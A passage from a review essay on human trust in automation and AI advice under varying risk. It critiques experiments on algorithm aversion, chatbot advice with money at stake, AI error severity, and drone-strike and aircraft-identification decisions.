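| A virtual height | Hoesterey and Onnasch | Composure | Clearly higher ratings, though the gap narrowed |
| Simulated traffic | He and colleagues | Nothing | Ratings rose as gaps shrank and braking hardened |
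| Bad weather and swerving | Ebinger and colleagues | Pay, as far as participants knew | Lower trust, which the swerves alone could explain |

Sato's threat of an extra hour in the laboratory sounds trivial, but it produced a large difference in ratings. This does not mean that it frightened people more than a 70-metre drop would, because Sato's threatened and unthreatened participants were different people, and each group rated its own situation without experiencing the other group's. Hoesterey and Onnasch's participants experienced both heights and could compare them.

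Both designs have weaknesses. People who see only one condition have no shared standard for their ratings. Johnson's participants may all have given the top rating because a diagnosis always seems important, whether the bonus is large or small. People who see both conditions can guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Someone who has just heard "you may have to repeat this if you do badly" may report a higher risk only because she noticed the warning, not because she feels more at risk.

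The timing of the question also matters. If the feeling of danger fades, answers given after the first block will overstate how much danger people felt in the last one. Participants asked only at the end, after coming through unharmed, may understate how worried they were earlier.

*No Risk No Trust* separated situational from relational risk, but many checks ask only how risky the task was, so a high rating may have nothing to do with the automation.

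### When a study finds no effect of "risk"

A study may find no effect of risk because its participants felt no difference in risk. If only a share q of them take the manipulation seriously, the average effect is q times the effect among those who do, and detecting it takes about 1/q² times as many participants. That is four times as many if half take it seriously, and about eleven times as many if 30% do.

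Tatasciore's experiment could probably detect a rise of about six percentage points in correct rejections. If the risk label mattered to only half of the students, that half would have had to improve by 12 points to raise the average by six.

Other explanations remain possible even when a manipulation check succeeds. People may feel the danger but have few ways to act on it, like Sato's participants, or they may have no better option, like someone who can't check a machine that outperforms her.

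Positive results need the same scrutiny. People may rely less on a machine in the "high-risk" condition because the machine seems worse, as Ebinger's swerving car may have seemed. A difference in how much control people feel in the manual and automated conditions could also produce an effect without any change in the danger.

Comparing people by how much risk they reported, instead of by their assigned condition, loses the benefit of random assignment, because nervous people may both report more risk and check more. Pearson and colleagues faced this difficulty because they measured perceived risk without varying the danger.

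A better method keeps the random assignment and divides its effect on behaviour by its effect on the ratings. If a threat raises perceived risk by 1.4 standard deviations and checking by 7 percentage points, the estimated effect is 5 points of checking per standard deviation of perceived risk. This only works if the threat changes behaviour entirely through the feeling the questionnaire measures, which is doubtful, since Hoesterey and Onnasch's participants mostly kept checking as that feeling faded.

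## Do the patterns hold for AI advice on grave decisions?

Most of the machines in these experiments did one narrow job, such as raising an alarm or steering a car. But a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, will answer almost any question fluently, and its users often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Many experiments on "high-stakes AI" have a serious setting but no low-stakes comparison, so they can't show whether people treat AI advice differently when more is at stake. In November 2025, Fike and colleagues searched for studies of AI advice under risk and kept six. Only one of these, an experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues, manipulated risk. In most of the six, the risk was part of a story and had no material consequences.

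### Choosing the worse adviser

Manual deliveries never failed in Liehner's study, so avoiding the automated vehicle was often sensible. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues made the human option worse than the machine. They told 143 German students that an algorithm would do a job successfully 70% of the time and a human expert 60% of the time. Each student chose between them for one of six jobs. Mistakes could cause serious harm in three of the jobs, which were driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The others were dating matches, recipes and weather forecasts.

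Students earned €4 for a success in any job, and a card drawn from a pack with the stated odds decided the result. Choosing the expert therefore cost a student 40 cents on average. In the serious jobs, 49% of students chose the expert, compared with 29% in the trivial ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people usually think harder about important decisions.

The students couldn't check either adviser's work, so the better performer was the right choice at any stakes. Their extra refusals lowered the chance of success in the jobs where failure would do the most harm. But the jobs differed in more than seriousness. Students may have doubted that a driverless car beats a chauffeur, or felt that a human should answer for a decision about someone's liberty. The researchers tried all ten ways of splitting the six jobs into two groups of three, and splitting them by seriousness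 gave the clearest difference. This is only weak evidence that seriousness caused the difference, because every other split keeps two of the three serious jobs together.

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, fixed this problem by varying only the consequences. They asked 150 students to choose an adviser for a company's business decision, either a management consultant who was right 60% of the time or a computer program that was right 70% of the time. When the decision would barely affect profits, 17% of students chose the consultant, compared with 31% when a mistake could destroy the company.

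This study has a better design but a less certain result. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about zero to 27 percentage points (p = 0.056). The researchers cite as support the 99 business students, whose preference for the consultant rose from 12% to 36%. But subtracting them from the totals shows that the preference fell among the other 51 students, from 7 of 23 to 6 of 28. Business students may have taken the scenario more seriously, but splitting a small sample can also produce differences like this by chance.

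The two experiments make it fairly likely that people turn to a human more as the consequences grow, even when the human performs worse. In both, though, the students' own reward stayed the same and only imaginary people or companies had more to lose.

### Paying for right answers from a chatbot

The largest test of stakes with language-model advice varied what participants themselves could win or lose on trivial questions. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose these questions because the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Each participant got six questions and could decline to answer any of them.

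Three of the experiments varied AI advice and stakes in combination. In the high-stakes groups, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. People were told about the payments once in the first experiment and reminded of them at every question in the second. The third also showed people the advice whether or not they wanted it.

| Experiment | Outcome | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
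|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments explained once (812 people) | Correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| | Declined | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Reminder at every question (843 people) | Correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| | Declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Reminder and automatic advice (853 people) | Correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |
| | Declined | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

People with something to lose relied on the AI less. In the first experiment, they asked for its advice on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for the other participants. In the second, they asked on 4.5, compared with 5.3. In the third, they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, and their accuracy still doubled, so they must have overridden some of it.

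But in the last two experiments, people with the AI were still less accurate than people without it, even with money at stake. The stakes closed only about a third of the gap. People could have avoided any loss by declining every question, but if the figures in the table are shares of all six questions, those with the AI and the reminders lost about 36 cents on average, while those without the AI lost about 3 cents.

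Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to decline, but they found no significant interaction of this kind in any of the three experiments. That conclusion depends partly on whether the effect is measured in absolute or relative terms. With reminders, higher stakes raised declining by 9 percentage points without the AI and 6 points with it. These increases are similar in absolute terms, but the first is a rise of less than a third and the second is a fourfold rise from a very low level.

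Accuracy did show an interaction in the last two experiments, where higher stakes improved it only for people who had the AI. This makes sense because having ten cents at stake doesn't give people knowledge they lack, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, but it can lead them to trust their own memory over the chatbot. Some people may also have looked up the answers online, which the researchers didn't record. If that were the main explanation, accuracy should also have risen with the stakes among people without the AI, who had the same reason to search.

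This still doesn't show that people got better at telling good advice from bad, because nearly all the advice was wrong and general suspicion would have raised scores just as well. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test a reliable adviser. Stronger models often answered most of these film questions correctly.

The researchers also argue that deferring to the AI can't count as sensible delegation, because the AI was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that, and many had presumably seen chatbots answer harder questions correctly. In the first experiment, when nothing was at stake, people with the AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, against 30 without it. Someone who is 76% sure should answer, since the payments favoured answering whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, so their main error was believing the AI. Stakes lowered this confidence only slightly,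 to 74, while people asked for advice less often, so again behaviour and ratings didn't move together.

In an earlier series of experiments, Shaw and Nave (not the Shaw who wrote the air defence study) secretly varied the AI's accuracy. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and incentives didn't eliminate the effect.

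### When higher stakes push people towards the AI

In Johnson's diagnosis task, the high-stakes group accepted more wrong advice, the opposite of Marcoccia's result, but did not report more trust in the AI. Johnson's evidence is weaker because it comes from only 52 participants, compared with about 2,500 in the three film experiments, but differences between the tasks could also explain the conflict.

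Johnson's participants had to give a diagnosis even if they trusted neither themselves nor the AI, whereas people answering the film questions could say "I don't know" without penalty. Some people also knew the films, which gave them a reason to overrule the chatbot, but nobody knew of Johnson's made-up disease before the training. This fits the pattern from older automation, where people in danger use a machine less when they have an alternative they feel able to carry out.

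In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf examined whether stakes affect the use of good and bad AI differently. Participants learned a pattern with advice from two AI partners, one more reliable than the other. The partners alternated every ten rounds. Some participants could earn money for performance. Some first went through the Trier Social Stress Test, which makes volunteers speak and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience.

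The money and the stress both affected how people relied on the more reliable AI, and the money had the stronger effect. Both had less effect, or none, with the less reliable AI. This is moderation, but the abstract doesn't give its direction. People used the two AIs more appropriately if the money made them follow the more reliable one more, but they made the same kind of mistake as Filiz's students if it made them follow that AI less.

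People took longer to reject the reliable AI's advice than to follow it, and longest when they were both stressed and paid for performance. McGuire and Bernkopf take this as a sign of more deliberate thinking, though the slower decisions in Johnson's experiment were no better.

### Bad mistakes and late mistakes

Stakes can also vary with the severity of the AI's errors. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images along with an AI's verdicts. In half the conditions, participants played military operators looking for security risks, and in the other half they played moderators protecting children on social media. Most participants saw the AI raise one false alarm, either severe or mild, at the start, at the end or at a random point. The others saw no mistakes.

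Trust averaged 3.03 on a five-point scale in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. The setting made no significant difference overall.

Freel and colleagues nonetheless conclude that high-stakes settings magnify the damage, because only the military groups differed significantly from each other in follow-up comparisons. This is weak support, because a severe mistake at the end lowered trust in both settings, by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 in the social media setting, relative to no mistakes. With about 23 people in each group, the social media effect could easily be real and as large as the military one.

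Some of this reaction is reasonable, because an AI that makes severe errors can be expected to do more harm than an equally accurate one that makes mild errors. Every group that saw a mistake saw the same accuracy, 13 right out of 14. The timing of a single mistake is little evidence about the AI, unless the AI is getting worse. Late mistakes probably count for more because they are fresh in memory, as in Lebiere's model.

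All of these results are ratings that people gave after the last image, and their behaviour may not change as much as their ratings. Fike and colleagues report that in an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, an AI's errors reduced reliance less than they reduced stated trust.

### Deciding whether to kill

Some of the most widely discussed experiments have grave settings but don't vary the stakes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw pictures of children and of the destruction from a drone strike, then played drone operators. They viewed eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been marked enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether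 to fire a missile.

The robot gave random opinions, agreeing with participants half the time whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, people changed their identification 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 students and 67% of the time in an online experiment with 423 people. In these cases, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

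People were selective about following the robot. If first answers in the laboratory were as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall, the averages imply that people abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. This estimate covers only the laboratory because the online experiment's averages don't fit its own statistical model in this way. People seem to have used their own uncertainty to decide whether to switch. Those who kept their first answer had started out 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who switched.

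Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the random disagreement that the robot was faulty, but twelve rounds are too few to support that inference. Someone who is right 72% of the time would agree with an independent robot that is right 90% of the time in about 68% of rounds. By chance, they would still agree in six or fewer of 12 rounds about 16% of the time. Participants got no feedback on their accuracy, and those online rated the robot as more capable of the task than themselves. Given that belief, switching when unsure was a sensible way to protect civilians.

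The experiment shows that people readily accept bad advice about killing when they are unsure and believe the adviser is competent. It can't show whether the seriousness of the decision made them more or less willing to accept the advice, because nobody did the same memory task with low stakes, such as with parcels instead of people. Robinette's evacuation experiment also lacked a low-stakes comparison.

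People were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, even though the researchers had told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. They apparently considered it worse to kill someone directly by mistake than to let someone be killed by mistake. Under signal detection theory, people should shift their decision criterion in a similar way when one kind of error is worse, but the instructions here gave them little reason to do so.

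### Security scenarios and experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants first answered under time pressure. Most then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the recommendation was right.

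People switched their answers after 23% of recommendations. For AI advice, the rate depended on their experience with AI and knowledge of it. The researchers' model estimated a rate of 20% for people with the least background, a peak of 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

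These rates combine switches to right and wrong advice, so a fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice or ignored good advice. The top of the scale also includes only 25 people, those who answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

People also did poorly on the task, averaging 2.65 correct out of 5 practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Anyone who believed that the adviser had been extensively tested should probably have followed it almost every time. If half the recommendations were wrong, the adviser would have disagreed with people about half the time, so switching 23% of the time means they gave way in a little under half of the disagreements. Given what they knew, rejecting the advice this often suggests underreliance, even though much of the advice was wrong.

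Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less likely to overrely on the algorithm, and the researchers think military training and exposure to AI may be the reason. But the cadets took the survey in May 2025, at least two years after the public did, when chatbots had become far more familiar. Cadets also differ from other young people in the motives that led them to join the army. Both groups faced the same imaginary stakes, so the study compares different decision-makers rather than different stakes.

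### Advice to act and advice to hold back

In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder et al. (2022) put participants' pay at risk but kept the payoffs the same for everyone. Participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, with a more reliable AI, a less reliable one or no AI. In Meyer's terms, they complied when they followed the AI's advice to bet and relied when they followed its advice to pass.

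The more reliable AI improved people's accuracy and sensitivity. They relied on it more but didn't comply with it more. It helped mainly by showing them when not to bet. Elder et al. link this to payoffs that encouraged risk-taking.

Payoffs affect whether a person should follow AI advice. Suppose a team wins half its games, and a bet on it gains 2 if the team wins and loses 1 if it doesn't. Betting is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 1/3, so a person with no advice should always bet. If an AI is right 80% of the time, the chance of winning is 80% when it recommends betting and 20% when it recommends passing, so only its advice to pass should change the person's decision. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the team still has a 40% chance of winning when the AI recommends passing, so a sensible person would bet anyway.

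If a losing bet costs 4 instead, betting is worthwhile only when the chance of winning is above 2/3. A person without advice should then never bet, so the 80% AI is useful only when it recommends betting. Higher stakes can therefore change which of an AI's recommendations deserve attention, even when its accuracy stays the same. Repeating Elder's experiment with a larger loss for some participants could test whether people adjust in this way.
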